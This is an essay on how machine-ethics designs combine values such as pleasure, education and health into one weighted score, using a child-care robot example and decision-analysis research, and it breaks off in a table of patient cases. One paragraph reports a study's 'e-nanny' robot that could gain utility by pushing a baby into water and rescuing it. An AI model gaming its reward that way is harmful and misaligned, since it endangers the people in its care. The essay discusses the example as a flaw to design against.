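# Weighing pleasure, education and health in one score: weighted averages in machine ethics

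## The child-care robot and the weighted average

Machine ethics draws on computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. It concerns the machine's own behaviour, such as what a car, a care robot or a piece of software ought to do when some of its options are better than others for the people around it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field, found 49 papers describing 48 such machines, and sorted the machines by the type of moral theory behind each one. Some machines follow rules or duties, as deontological theories require. Consequentialist machines compare the outcomes of the available actions and take the action with the best outcome.

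In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) listed what a consequentialist robot would need: a description of the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting where each action leads, and a method of evaluating the resulting situation. Gips thought the prediction would be extremely difficult to program, but he considered the evaluation the ethical part. He wrote that most proposed evaluation methods multiply each person's happiness or well-being by a weight for that person and add up the results. Utilitarians give everyone the same weight. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight.

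Gips's weights set how much each person counts. A similar difficulty arises even with only one person, because a life can go well in one respect and badly in another. His formula uses a single number for each person's good, and he noted that what this number measures depends on one's theory of value. If pleasure, education and health all matter in their own right, someone has to combine them to get that number. That takes another set of weights, for kinds of value, and it is hard to say what would make one such set right.

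### Play or a sweet

*The crying shame of robot nannies*, by Sharkey and Sharkey, described manufacturers developing childcare robots with the long-term aim of creating surrogate carers. Suppose such a robot is looking after a child for an afternoon and can either play with the child or give the child a sweet. Its designers have decided that three dimensions of value matter (a dimension is one respect in which an option can be good or bad), and they have scored both options on each dimension from 0 to 10. The scores are invented for illustration.

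| Option | Pleasure | Education | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Sweet | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The child enjoys the sweet more, but playing teaches the child something and involves some running about. The designers therefore need a rule for trading a gain in pleasure against losses in education and health. They wouldn't need one if one option did at least as well as the other on all three dimensions and better on one, because any set of positive weights would then favour that option.

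The usual rule is a weighted average. The designers multiply each score by the weight for its dimension and add up the results, choosing weights that are never negative and that add up to 1:

total = (weight on pleasure × pleasure) + (weight on education × education) + (weight on health × health)

The robot then takes the option with the higher weighted average. With equal weights of one third, playing gets (6 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.67 and the sweet gets (9 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 3.67, so the robot plays. Any rule that turns several scores into a single number is called a scalarisation, and the weighted average is the simplest one.

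If pleasure has a variable weight *w*, and education and health share the rest equally, they each get (1 − *w*) / 2. The total for playing is then 5.5 + 0.5*w*, and the total for the sweet is 1 + 8*w*. The two totals are equal when *w* is 0.6.

| Weight on pleasure | Total for play | Total for sweet | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 1.00 | plays |
| 0.33 | 5.67 | 3.67 | plays |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 5.00 | plays |
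| 0.6 | 5.80 | 5.80 | has a tie |
| 0.7 | 5.85 | 6.60 | gives the sweet |
| 1 | 6.00 | 9.00 | gives the sweet |

The equal split between education and health makes little difference to the pleasure weight at which the robot switches. It switches at about 0.57 if all the remaining weight goes to health, and at about 0.63 if it all goes to education.

A weight of 0.6 is easier to think about as an exchange rate, meaning how much of one dimension makes up for the loss of one unit of another. At the switching point the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so it takes three points of education, or three of health, to make up for one lost point of pleasure. Anyone who thinks that fewer than three points would make up for it should want the robot to play, and anyone who thinks that it would take more than three should want it to give the sweet. (This supposes that a point means something definite on each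 scale. If the designers stretch or shrink a scale, they have to change its weight to match.)

The scores do not determine whether the weight on pleasure should be above or below 0.6, and better measurement would not settle it either. Suppose a psychologist watches the child for a month and reports that the sweet should score only 7 for pleasure. The switching point then rises to about 0.82, and the designers still have to decide whether pleasure should weigh more or less than that. Watching the child can improve the estimates of what each option does for the child, but it cannot show how much one kind of effect matters compared with another, which is what a weight expresses.

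The bottom row of the table, where only pleasure counts, has a long history. According to an article in Scientific American, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill treated ethical decisions as a "moral arithmetic" that adds units of pleasure and subtracts units of displeasure for everyone affected. A hedonist of this sort would not give education and health separate weights. But he need not choose the sweet, because he would also count the pleasures that education and health bring later. The invented scores omit these pleasures, which could easily total more than three points over a childhood.

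A designer who uses no weights and programs the robot always to play makes the same choice as one who sets a weight below 0.6. Omitting a dimension likewise has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and three dimensions are few for a robot in a family home. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 publications on social robots, most of them about healthcare and a few about education or the home, and identified values including welfare, autonomy, privacy, truth and connectedness to other people. A robot that plays with a child all afternoon may be bad for some of these, for instance if the child grows dependent on it or sees less of other children.

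Designers can also make mistakes in the calculation other than choosing a bad weight. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) imagined an "e-nanny" robot that maximises its total utility over time. They gave a utility of −0.2 to the state where a baby is in the water and 0.5 to the state where someone has rescued the baby. A robot that adds up these numbers gains 0.3 every time it pushes the baby in and pulls it out again. Averaging over the states does not fix this, because one rescue averages 0.15, and so does a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue. Yun and his co-authors therefore tried formulas that penalise the robot for harm it has caused, and these rank the single rescue higher.

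Everybody already knows that the robot must not push babies into lakes, so the designers can test their formulas on the lake case and reject any that recommend it. They cannot check the weights in the same way using the choice between playing and the sweet, because it has no agreed answer, at least for weights anywhere near 0.6.

### Three things "arbitrary" can mean

A natural objection is that the weights are arbitrary. This can mean at least three different things, and answering one version of the objection may not answer the others.

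One complaint is that no correct weight exists. On this view, designers who argue over 0.55 and 0.65 are not disagreeing about anything that could be true or false, and the choice between playing and the sweet may be a hard one, where neither option is better and the two are not exactly equal. Tolmeijer and her co-authors contrast ethical machines with image classifiers. Engineers can test a classifier against the fact of whether a picture shows a certain kind of animal, but it is controversial whether there are objective, universal moral values to test an ethical machine against.

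Another possible objection is that a correct weight exists but nobody can know what it is. Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" here and asked how anyone could predict pleasure or happiness in a way that is additive, or even comparable between people. Comparing a child's pleasure with the same child's education looks no easier than comparing two people's pleasure. Tolmeijer and her co-authors add that different measures of utility can lead to different outcomes. If the only problem is that we don't know the weight, research might reduce the uncertainty, and a designer could meanwhile work with a range of weights.

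The last complaint is that the decision is not the manufacturer's to make, which parents could object to even if the manufacturer picked exactly the weight they would have picked. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) addresses this worry in a design for service robots. Users supply the robot's measures of utility, and the paper recommends that software engineers should not define the ethical dimensions without ethicists or groups of users. This arrangement is harder to apply when the user is a child. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) points out that a caretaker robot need not follow a child's instructions, and that the child also has to learn how to behave in society. The child, who has the most at stake, is therefore a poor candidate for setting the weights, and the adults who might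 do it instead may disagree.

The complaint that no weight is correct is separate from the complaint that the designer has no right to choose one. Even if no weight is correct, the parents may still be the right people to pick one, much as they pick the child's bedtime. And knowing the correct weight would not give an engineer the right to impose it on other people's children. So a designer who hears that the weights are arbitrary needs to find out which complaint is meant before answering it. A survey of parents might help with the complaint about who gets to choose, but it is much less clear that a survey could supply a correct weight where none exists.

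### The same problem in a working design

The play-or-sweet choice is artificially simple, but roboticists face choices with the same structure when they build machines for children. Spaulding and Breazeal's *Learning Behavior Policies for Interactive Educational Play* describes a robot, then under development at the MIT Media Lab, that teaches a child words in a second language through a game. The robot and the child sit on either side of a tablet. A picture appears, and whichever player taps a button first says the word for it. A speech recognition system checks the pronunciation, and a player who says the word correctly wins the round. The robot has the timing of each picture in advance, so it can always tap first, and its decisions largely determine how each round goes.

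In each round the robot has three possible moves, which Spaulding and Breazeal match to three objectives. It can tap first and say the word correctly, which teaches the child the word. It can hold back and let the child try, which helps the robot assess what the child already knows. Or it can tap first and get the word wrong, which is meant to keep the game fluent and the child engaged, presumably because a robot that never makes a mistake is no fun to play against. The benefits of these objectives appear over different lengths of time, and Spaulding and Breazeal accept that keeping the child engaged may work against both teaching and assessment in the short run. But if the robot neglects engagement, the child may stop playing.

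An earlier robot that both of them had worked on gives some reason to take the tension seriously. It learned to play with children by imitating a human operator, and its decisions depended only on social cues and the state of the interaction, with no model of what the child knew. Spaulding and Breazeal report that it largely succeeded at engaging the children, but that the researchers found no significant educational effect. This is one prototype, and it does not show that fun and learning conflict in general, since a good game can offer both. But it suggests that a designer cannot assume children will learn just because the play goes well.

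For the new robot, Spaulding and Breazeal proposed a planning model with several objectives. Models of this type are for machines that act step by step and cannot observe everything that matters, such as the state of the child's vocabulary. The model can keep a separate reward for each objective, which makes the trade-off visible but postpones settling it. The robot still makes only one move per round, so at some stage a weighted average or some other rule has to rank a bit of teaching against a bit of fun. The researchers were describing work in progress and did not propose any weights.

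There are roughly four replies to the problem. Defenders of a single score can appeal to a result cited in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that numerical utilities can express any ethical system whose preferences are complete and transitive, meaning that it ranks every pair of outcomes and never ranks them in a circle. Others would get the weights from people, by asking parents what trade-offs they would make or by observing their choices. Philosophers who think that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured in a common unit, deny that any exact set of weights is correct. Finally, some critics object to adding values together because they think that certain values take priority over others, must not fall below a minimum, or matter differently in different situations. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes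 a medical robot that could leave one patient to die while it recharges so that it can revive more patients later. At least some ethicists would forbid the robot to leave.

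## The case for a single score

Some defenders of a single score think that everything good comes down to one thing, usually pleasure, so there are no separate values to weigh. Others accept that pleasure, education and health all matter, and argue that the weights between them are exchange rates, which an analyst can measure by asking people how much of one they would give up for more of another.

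### Only pleasure counts

Jeremy Bentham's moral arithmetic rests on the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. He also considered whether it tends to lead to more pleasures (its fecundity), whether it tends to lead to pains (a pleasure that does not is "pure"), and how many people share in it. Play and the sweet probably differ most in fecundity and purity. A child who picks up some new words during a game may enjoy stories more for years afterwards, while a child who eats a lot of sweets may get toothache.

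A follower of Bentham has to predict how much pleasure education will bring, rather than weigh education against pleasure. That is extremely hard, but it is at least an empirical question.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped to turn a version of this calculation into a program, which they called Jeremy. For each possible action and each person, the program needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from −2 to 2, its duration (in days, for example) and its probability. It then computes

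total net pleasure = sum over all the people of (intensity × duration × probability)

and picks the action with the highest total. Jeremy only does the arithmetic, so somebody else has to supply the predictions. The Andersons thought that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as people do, because people tend to estimate instead of calculating, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of the things they could do. They did not end up as Benthamites, though. They objected that the theory can sacrifice one person for the greater good of others, and their later programs balance several duties.

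Suppose the sweet has a 0.9 probability of giving the child a strong pleasure (2) for 15 minutes, and play has a 0.8 probability of giving a mild pleasure (1) for 45 minutes. If we ignore later effects, the sweet scores 2 × 15 × 0.9 = 27 and play scores 1 × 45 × 0.8 = 36. Jeremy would recommend play, even though the calculation doesn't include education or health.

But this result depends on treating a minute of strong pleasure as twice as good as a minute of mild pleasure. A designer who thinks it's more than about 2.7 times as good should want the robot to give the sweet. The designer can't derive the right ratio from the claim that only pleasure matters, so he still needs an exchange rate, this time between intensity and duration. A hedonist could reply that intensity is a real quantity and that a 2 means twice as much of it as a 1. That may be true, but someone has to show that the experiences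 rated 2 are twice as intense as those rated 1, and a rating scale with a handful of levels isn't enough to show that.

In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a household robot that would maximise human well-being. The first version would mop floors, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while monitoring one person's vital signs, which are easier to measure than pleasure. It would score outcomes from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs, and follow the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, weighted by probability. The second version would add Bentham's pleasures and pains, partly through a questionnaire, and the third would aim at something like happiness and take a second person into account.

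Cloos argues that vital signs avoid arbitrariness because their best values are the same for the whole species, such as a blood pressure of 120/80. This seems true of the ends of the scale but not the middle. He suggests, for example, that a body temperature of 104°F, a high but non-fatal fever, might get −800. A gamble with a 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health also averages −800, so a robot using this scale would rank the certain fever and the gamble equally. Hardly anyone who saw this implication would accept that number. Designers can learn from biology which temperatures kill, but they still have to decide how bad the non-fatal ones are compared with death.

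John Stuart Mill, also a utilitarian, raised a further difficulty for Bentham's approach. He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the pleasures of the intellect are better than those of the body. His test was to ask people who have experienced both kinds which they prefer. If the pleasure of learning is worth *k* times as much as a pleasure of taste with the same intensity and duration, the designers again need a weight, *k*. For example, if they count strong pleasures as four times as good as mild ones, the sweet scores 54 and play scores 36. Counting the pleasure of play as one and a half times as valuable makes the scores equal again.

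Mill's test is also hard to apply to a small child, who has not yet read a novel and so cannot compare that pleasure with the pleasure of eating a sweet. Adults have had both pleasures, but they may not remember how much they enjoyed sweets when they were four.

Bentham would have rejected Mill's distinction. He thought that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. This keeps the theory simple, but it will not persuade a parent who thinks that some knowledge is worth having even if it never makes the child happier. The calculus is based on the assumption that such parents are wrong, and it includes no argument against them. People who already accept hedonism can use it to avoid setting weights between pleasure, education and health, but they then need new weights within pleasure.

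### Weights as exchange rates

Multi-attribute utility theory starts from the parent's own list of values and doesn't try to reduce it to a single value. (Decision analysts use "attribute" for what machine ethicists might call a dimension of value.) Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the classic account in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Analysts have applied the method to very large problems. In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) mention a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 systems on 134 attributes and added up the results.

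The theory describes the preferences of a particular person or group. An analyst can use it to determine whether a weighted sum can represent those preferences and, if so, to find the weights. The theory doesn't imply that the preferences are morally correct.

The main condition for a weighted sum is preferential independence. Pleasure and education are preferentially independent of health if the trade-offs between them do not depend on how healthy the child is. If the parents would give up one point of pleasure for three points of education when the child is well, the condition requires them to accept the same trade when the child has a fever. Many parents would not, because they think a sick child should be comfortable and can learn later. Mutual preferential independence means that trade-offs within any group of dimensions never depend on the levels of the dimensions outside it.

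If there are at least three dimensions and the parents' preferences meet this condition, then, as Smith and Dyer explain, an additive formula can represent them:

value = (weight on pleasure × *v*₁(pleasure)) + (weight on education × *v*₂(education)) + (weight on health × *v*₃(health))

Each *v* converts the level on one dimension into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights add up to 1. Only one set of scores and weights fits a given set of preferences. The formula ranks outcomes that are certain to happen. With only two dimensions, the theorem needs a slightly different condition.

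The theorem guarantees only that some suitable scores exist, not that the designers' scores are suitable. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who cares about the quality of her life, its length and how much she can consume, and who combines them by multiplying. Her preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks her which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally answer 0.6, but the additive formula that fits her preferences puts the midpoint at 0.447. An analyst who scores each dimension from her natural answers and adds the scores will sometimes rank her options wrongly, and would even give credit for perfect health that lasts zero years.

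But a better quality of life matters more to her if she has longer to enjoy it. To score each dimension separately, as the robot's designers did, an analyst must also assume what Dyer and his colleague Rakesh Sarin called difference independence, which means that the size of an improvement on one dimension does not depend on the levels of the others. For the robot, a rise in education from 0 to 5 would have to be as big an improvement for a sick child as for a healthy one. Smith and Dyer's article is written as an argument between them, and in it Smith admits that he had not appreciated this assumption, although analysts rely on it all the time.

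A robot also has to choose without knowing how the afternoon will turn out, and for that it needs a formula that ranks gambles. Consider two of them, with health the same throughout:

- an even chance of 10 for both pleasure and education, or 0 for both
- an even chance of 10 for pleasure and 0 for education, or the reverse

Suppose two gambles each give pleasure an even chance of 10 or 0, and do the same for education, but differ in which outcomes occur together. Additive independence requires people to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each dimension the same chances of the same outcomes. If they are, a weighted sum of utilities can represent their preferences, and its expected value ranks the gambles correctly.

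A parent who wants to be sure that the child gets something out of the afternoon will prefer the second gamble, and no additive utility function can represent that preference. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* used weaker conditions to derive more general formulas, which can represent it and include the additive formula as a special case. With two dimensions on scales from 0 to 1, the general formula adds a term for the product of the two scores. If pleasure and education each have a coefficient of 0.6 and their product has a coefficient of −0.2, the first gamble is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6, which matches the parent's preference.

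These conditions limit when the theory supports a weighted average, but they also make it more useful than a weighted average alone, because an analyst can test them. Before choosing a formula, the analyst can ask the parents about the fever case and the two gambles. If their answers violate the conditions, the analyst can redefine the dimensions or use a formula that doesn't simply add them.

### Finding the weights

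Assuming that the conditions hold, the analyst can find the weights by asking about swings from the worst level of a dimension to the best. For the robot, a session with the parents might go as follows:

1. Agree on what 0 and 10 mean for each dimension. For pleasure, 0 could be the dullest afternoon the child is likely to have with the robot and 10 the most enjoyable.
2. Ask the parents to imagine an afternoon that scores 0 for pleasure, education and health.
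3. Ask which one they would raise to 10 if they could raise only one. Suppose they choose health. Give that swing 100 points.
4. Ask how much each of the other swings is worth by comparison. Suppose they give education 80 points and pleasure 70.
5. Divide each number by the total of 250. The weights are then 0.4 for health, 0.32 for education and 0.28 for pleasure.
6. Check the result against a trade. On these weights, raising education from 0 to 10 is worth exactly as much as raising health from 0 to 8. If the parents disagree, go back and change the points.

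With these weights play gets 5.68 and the sweet gets 3.32, so the robot plays.

The analyst never asks how important health is in general. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls that general importance an importance weight and distinguishes it from a swing weight, which depends on how much each dimension can change. Parents may think health is far more important than pleasure and still give it a small swing weight, because nothing the robot does in one afternoon will affect the child's health much.

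Some economists doubt that comparisons of swings mean anything. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote that if someone asked him whether one improvement was bigger than another, he would ask what the question meant. Choosing between two options shows which one a person prefers, but no choice corresponds directly to the judgement that moving from A to B is a bigger improvement than moving from C to D.

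Using money is one way to make the question concrete. In Smith and Dyer's example, a doctor is indifferent between a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, so the better location is worth $20,000 a year to her. The same method could in principle put a price on an afternoon's education. Adding up such prices assumes that the doctor would pay the same for Los Angeles whatever her salary, but people often pay more for things when they are richer. Smith and Dyer conclude that the money method relies on the same independence assumptions as the swing method, plus this extra one. Dyer adds that in his experience people are quite willing to compare improvements without any mention of money.

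### Why a weight needs a scale

The effect of equal weights depends on the scale used for each score, so they aren't a neutral starting point. If the designers keep the three equal weights but widen the pleasure scale to run from 0 to 100, perhaps because they have bought a more precise sensor, pleasure will have more influence on the total even though nothing about the child or the options has changed.

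| Option | Pleasure (0–100) | Education (0–10) | Health (0–10) | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 60 | 5 | 6 | 23.67 |
| Sweet | 90 | 0 | 2 | 30.67 |

The sweet now wins by 30.67 to 23.67, whereas on the old scale it lost by 3.67 to 5.67. Keeping equal weights after the change has the same effect as giving pleasure a weight of 0.83 on the old scale, well above the switching point of 0.6. To keep the same trade-offs, the designers would have to divide the weight on pleasure by ten and then rescale all three weights to add up to 1. Pleasure would get about 0.05 and the others about 0.48 each, and play would win by 8.10 to 5.24.

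A statement that pleasure, education and health "count equally" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what a point is on each scale and what the ends of the scale represent. Some analysts give the worst option being compared a 0 on each dimension and the best a 10, which Monat calls a local scale. On this scale, a full 10 points of pleasure would cover only the small gap between play and the sweet, and the switching weight for pleasure would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 even though the parents' preferences had not changed.

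People are not good at making this kind of adjustment. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the range of outcomes and elicited weights with two methods. Subjects changed their weights by less than the theory requires with both methods, although the error was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. According to Monat's review, the scores in this study ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34 on an index of range sensitivity, where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none.

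The weights people give depend considerably on how they are asked. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). When he asked people directly how important each attribute was, its range had practically no effect on their answers. Their answers to swing and trade-off questions adjusted more to the range, but still too little. Monat puts the index at 0.12 for direct questions, 0.62 for swing questions and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Trade-off questions also led people to give more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did, so two analysts using different methods may get different weights from the same parents.

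Errors of this size can change a decision. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. She is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0. The cheapest therefore wins easily, although it saves her at most $200 and is the worst or joint worst on everything else. If she adjusted her weights fully for the narrow range of prices, the weight on price would fall to about 0.18 and the most expensive car would win. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing questions, the cheapest car still wins under Monat's weights, by 5.07 to 4.94.

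Many decision analysts recommend swing or trade-off questions because people adjust their weights to the range of outcomes more when they answer them. But Monat thinks people have settled views about importance which they are reluctant to change. He therefore recommends that analysts fix each scale by the best and worst outcomes the decision maker can realistically imagine, and then ask about importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) offer some support for his diagnosis in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, where they suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance. Wide, fixed scales would suit a robot that makes thousands of different choices, because its designers couldn't interview the parents again before each one. But two parents may imagine very different best and worst afternoons, and then the same weight of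 0.4 will mean different things to them.

The experiments show that an analyst's first estimate of people's exchange rates may be far off, but none shows that people have no exchange rates. Such errors matter most when the weights are close to a switching point. A weight on pleasure of 0.2 could be wrong by a lot without changing what the robot does, but the same error in a weight of 0.58 could change it.

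### Dimensions with different kinds of scale

The swing method also assumes that differences between scores are meaningful on every dimension. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) examines what happens if they are not, and distinguishes three kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking, like the finishing order of a race. An interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, also lets us compare differences, but its zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, like length, has a real zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice as long as another.

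The dimensions of a good life might not all have the same kind of scale. Hedden and Nebel suggest that pleasure could have a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal one. Education could be ordinal too. If the designers know only that play teaches the child more than the sweet does, they have no reason to give play a 5 for education rather than a 1, since both are higher than the sweet's 0. With weights of 0.5 on pleasure and 0.25 each on education and health, the sweet scores 5.00, while play scores 5.75 if its education value is 5 and 4.75 if it is 1.

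Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a theorem that seems to turn this into a general objection. Suppose a rule ranks options using only their scores on each dimension. It must produce a complete and consistent ranking for any scores, prefer an option that is better on every dimension, and not jump suddenly when scores change slightly. It must also give the same ranking if someone rescales a dimension in any way that its type of scale permits. Khmelnitskaya showed that if the dimensions fall into at least two groups with no common measure, a rule can meet all these conditions only by ignoring every group except one. A robot whose three dimensions are not comparable at all would have to rank its options by pleasure alone, education alone or health alone.

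The rescaling condition rules out exchange rates. Suppose, for example, that losing one point of pleasure and gaining three points of education leaves an afternoon exactly as good as before. Under the condition, stretching or shrinking either scale separately doesn't change the ranking. So if we multiply the pleasure numbers by ten and halve the education numbers, losing ten points of pleasure and gaining one and a half points of education must also leave the afternoon exactly as good. But the second trade loses more pleasure and gains less education than the first, so the two can't be equally good.

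Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to escape the theorem. One could give up the demand for a complete ranking, or allow one value to take absolute priority over others, but they don't think either would work for every concept with several dimensions. They also dislike comparing the dimensions directly, because asking whether a person has more knowledge than pleasure seems nonsensical to them.

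Hedden and Nebel favour the reply that the rescaling condition confuses a change of units with a real change. If a designer relabels one point of pleasure as ten, the child loses as much as before, so the exchange rate should change with the label. But if the child really loses ten times as much pleasure, the trade is worse and the ranking should reflect that. Khmelnitskaya's framework represents both cases in the same way because it contains only numbers. Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. There is then little reason to insist that the ranking stay the same when those quantities change.

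This reply fits the example of the 100-point scale well. The designers got a different answer because they changed the unit but forgot to change the weight, and attaching each weight to a unit fixes this. But Hedden and Nebel only answer an objection to combining dimensions. They do not defend any particular way of doing so, and they accept that it may sometimes be indeterminate which way is right. To include an ordinal dimension in a sum, someone still has to pick numbers for its ranks, and the ranking itself gives no reason to pick one set over another.

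Designers could avoid some of the difficulty by multiplying scores instead of adding them. If every score is positive and measured from a real zero, changing the units of pleasure multiplies every option's combined score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. (Khmelnitskaya's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers rules that must also handle negative scores.) But the sweet's score of 0 for education would make its combined score 0, however much the child enjoyed it. Designers would also still need weights, as powers of the scores, to make some dimensions count for more than others.

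A decision analyst has another answer that doesn't depend on any of this. She can agree that knowledge and pleasure share no natural unit and still ask the parents which of two swings they would prefer. If they answer consistently, their answers fix an exchange rate. However, this would be the parents' rate, and it won't satisfy a critic who wants the correct one.

### Trading without stating the weights

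The best argument for a single score is that a robot programmed without weights still acts as if it had some. If its choices are consistent, they show roughly how much education and health it takes to make up for a loss of pleasure, and writing down the weights only makes these trade-offs visible.

If designers program a robot with a long list of rules and no numbers, they may never have thought about weights, but an outsider could work them out from what the robot does. Suppose the robot chooses play over the sweet, which scores 9 for pleasure. On the child's birthday, the alternative to play is a slice of cake that scores 10 for pleasure and is otherwise just like the sweet, and the robot gives the child the cake. If education and health share the remaining weight equally, the first choice implies a weight on pleasure below 0.6, and the second implies one above 0.53. A few more choices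 would narrow the range further.

The same reasoning can expose a mistake. Suppose the robot refuses the child the sweet but hands over a biscuit that scores only 8 for pleasure, with the same 0 for education and 2 for health. The first choice requires a weight below 0.6 and the second requires one above 0.69, so no weight fits both. Unless the cases differ in some way that the three scores leave out, the robot is giving the child a worse treat after refusing a better one, and that can't be defended as respect for the complexity of the child's good.

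The argument has two weaknesses. A complete and consistent ranking guarantees that some numerical score exists, but it guarantees a weighted sum only if preferential independence also holds. Parents who trade pleasure for education at one rate when their child is well and at another when she is sick are consistent, but no single set of weights describes their preferences. The argument also assumes that the chooser ranks every pair of options, which people who think some values are incommensurable will deny.

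It also doesn't show that the weights implied by a robot's choices are good, since a robot that gives out sweets all afternoon is consistent too. If the designers state the weights, a parent can see that the robot gives up a point of pleasure only for at least three points of education, and can object before the robot comes into the house. The parent will probably notice the same trade only after the child's teeth have decayed if the designers leave it implicit in a list of rules.

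## The case for taking the weights from people

Designers who can't say which weight on pleasure is correct could still try to find out which weights people use, by collecting judgements about particular cases and looking for the weights that fit them best. People would only have to say which of two options is better, as parents, nurses and ethicists do all the time without numbers. An analyst who asks about swings, by contrast, needs parents to put numbers on their values.

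### Learning from a trainer's verdicts

After Jeremy, a program that did Bentham's arithmetic, the Andersons wrote one that learned its weights. They called it W.D. after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties and listed seven: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. He gave no formula for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case.

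The user tells W.D. how far each action would satisfy or violate each duty. For each action, the program multiplies these levels by the weights of the duties and adds up the results, then recommends the action with the highest total. If a trainer disagrees with the recommendation, the program shifts its weights towards the duties that support the trainer's answer.

The child-care robot could learn in a similar way. Suppose it starts with weights of 0.7 for pleasure and 0.15 each for education and health. It recommends the sweet, which scores 6.60 to play's 5.85, and a trainer tells it that playing is right. A simple rule would take play's score minus the sweet's score on each dimension, multiply it by 0.02, and add the result to that dimension's weight. The weights become 0.64, 0.25 and 0.23, and play now scores 6.47 to the sweet's 6.22. If we rescale the weights to add up to 1, pleasure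 gets 0.57.

The weight ends up just below the switching point of 0.6 because the robot stops learning once it gets the case right. A robot that started with equal weights would have recommended play from the start and kept its weight of 0.33. Both robots give the trainer's answer in this case, but they would give different answers in others, so the trainer has to supply a good variety of cases.

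The Andersons came to think that fixed weights could not capture how duties relate to each other, however many cases a trainer supplied. Their next program, MedEthEx, therefore learned a rule. It covers one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are respecting the patient's autonomy, not harming the patient (non-maleficence) and promoting the patient's welfare (beneficence). Each action satisfies or violates each duty to a degree between −2 and 2.

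MedEthEx begins with the hypothesis that every action is better than every other. The Andersons gave it four cases with the right answer, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of the wrong answer. The program adds conditions to the hypothesis until the hypothesis covers all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The resulting principle was that a health-care worker should challenge a decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

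The dilemma has only 18 possible cases on this scale, and the principle gave the right answer in all 14 that the program had not seen. The Andersons took the right answers from a discussion of similar cases in one book, Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others*, and assumed that bioethicists agree with them.

They then used the principle in a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good it could do, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur or that good to be lost. As time passes, the duties to prevent harm and to help become more pressing. The robot reminds the patient once the principle favours doing so, and if the patient keeps refusing and the stakes become high enough, it e-mails the doctor. The Andersons wrote in Scientific American that, as far as they knew, it was the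 first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions.

In the same article they said that machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. This rule is easy to accept for a robot with one task and a doctor on call, but a child-care robot that followed it strictly might have to ask a parent before every game.

### Six patients who refuse treatment

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, returned to weights. They used the Andersons' dilemma with the same three duties, and tested their program on six cases from Buchanan and Brock. Each action gets a score from −1 to 1 for how well it serves each duty, and the program computes

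morality = (1 × autonomy) + (0.74 × non-maleficence) + (0.52 × beneficence)

Pontier and Hoorn's system also adds 2 to the total of any action with the maximum score for autonomy, so that it always accepts a fully autonomous decision. Pontier and Hoorn chose the three weights by hand instead of learning them from data. They based the order on the Andersons' account of the consensus in medical ethics, which they read as putting autonomy first and beneficence last.

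| Why the patient refuses, and what | Experts | Try again | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrational fear; a life-saving antibiotic | try again | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| 2. Religious belief; a life-saving antibiotic | accept | 0.76 | 1.74 |
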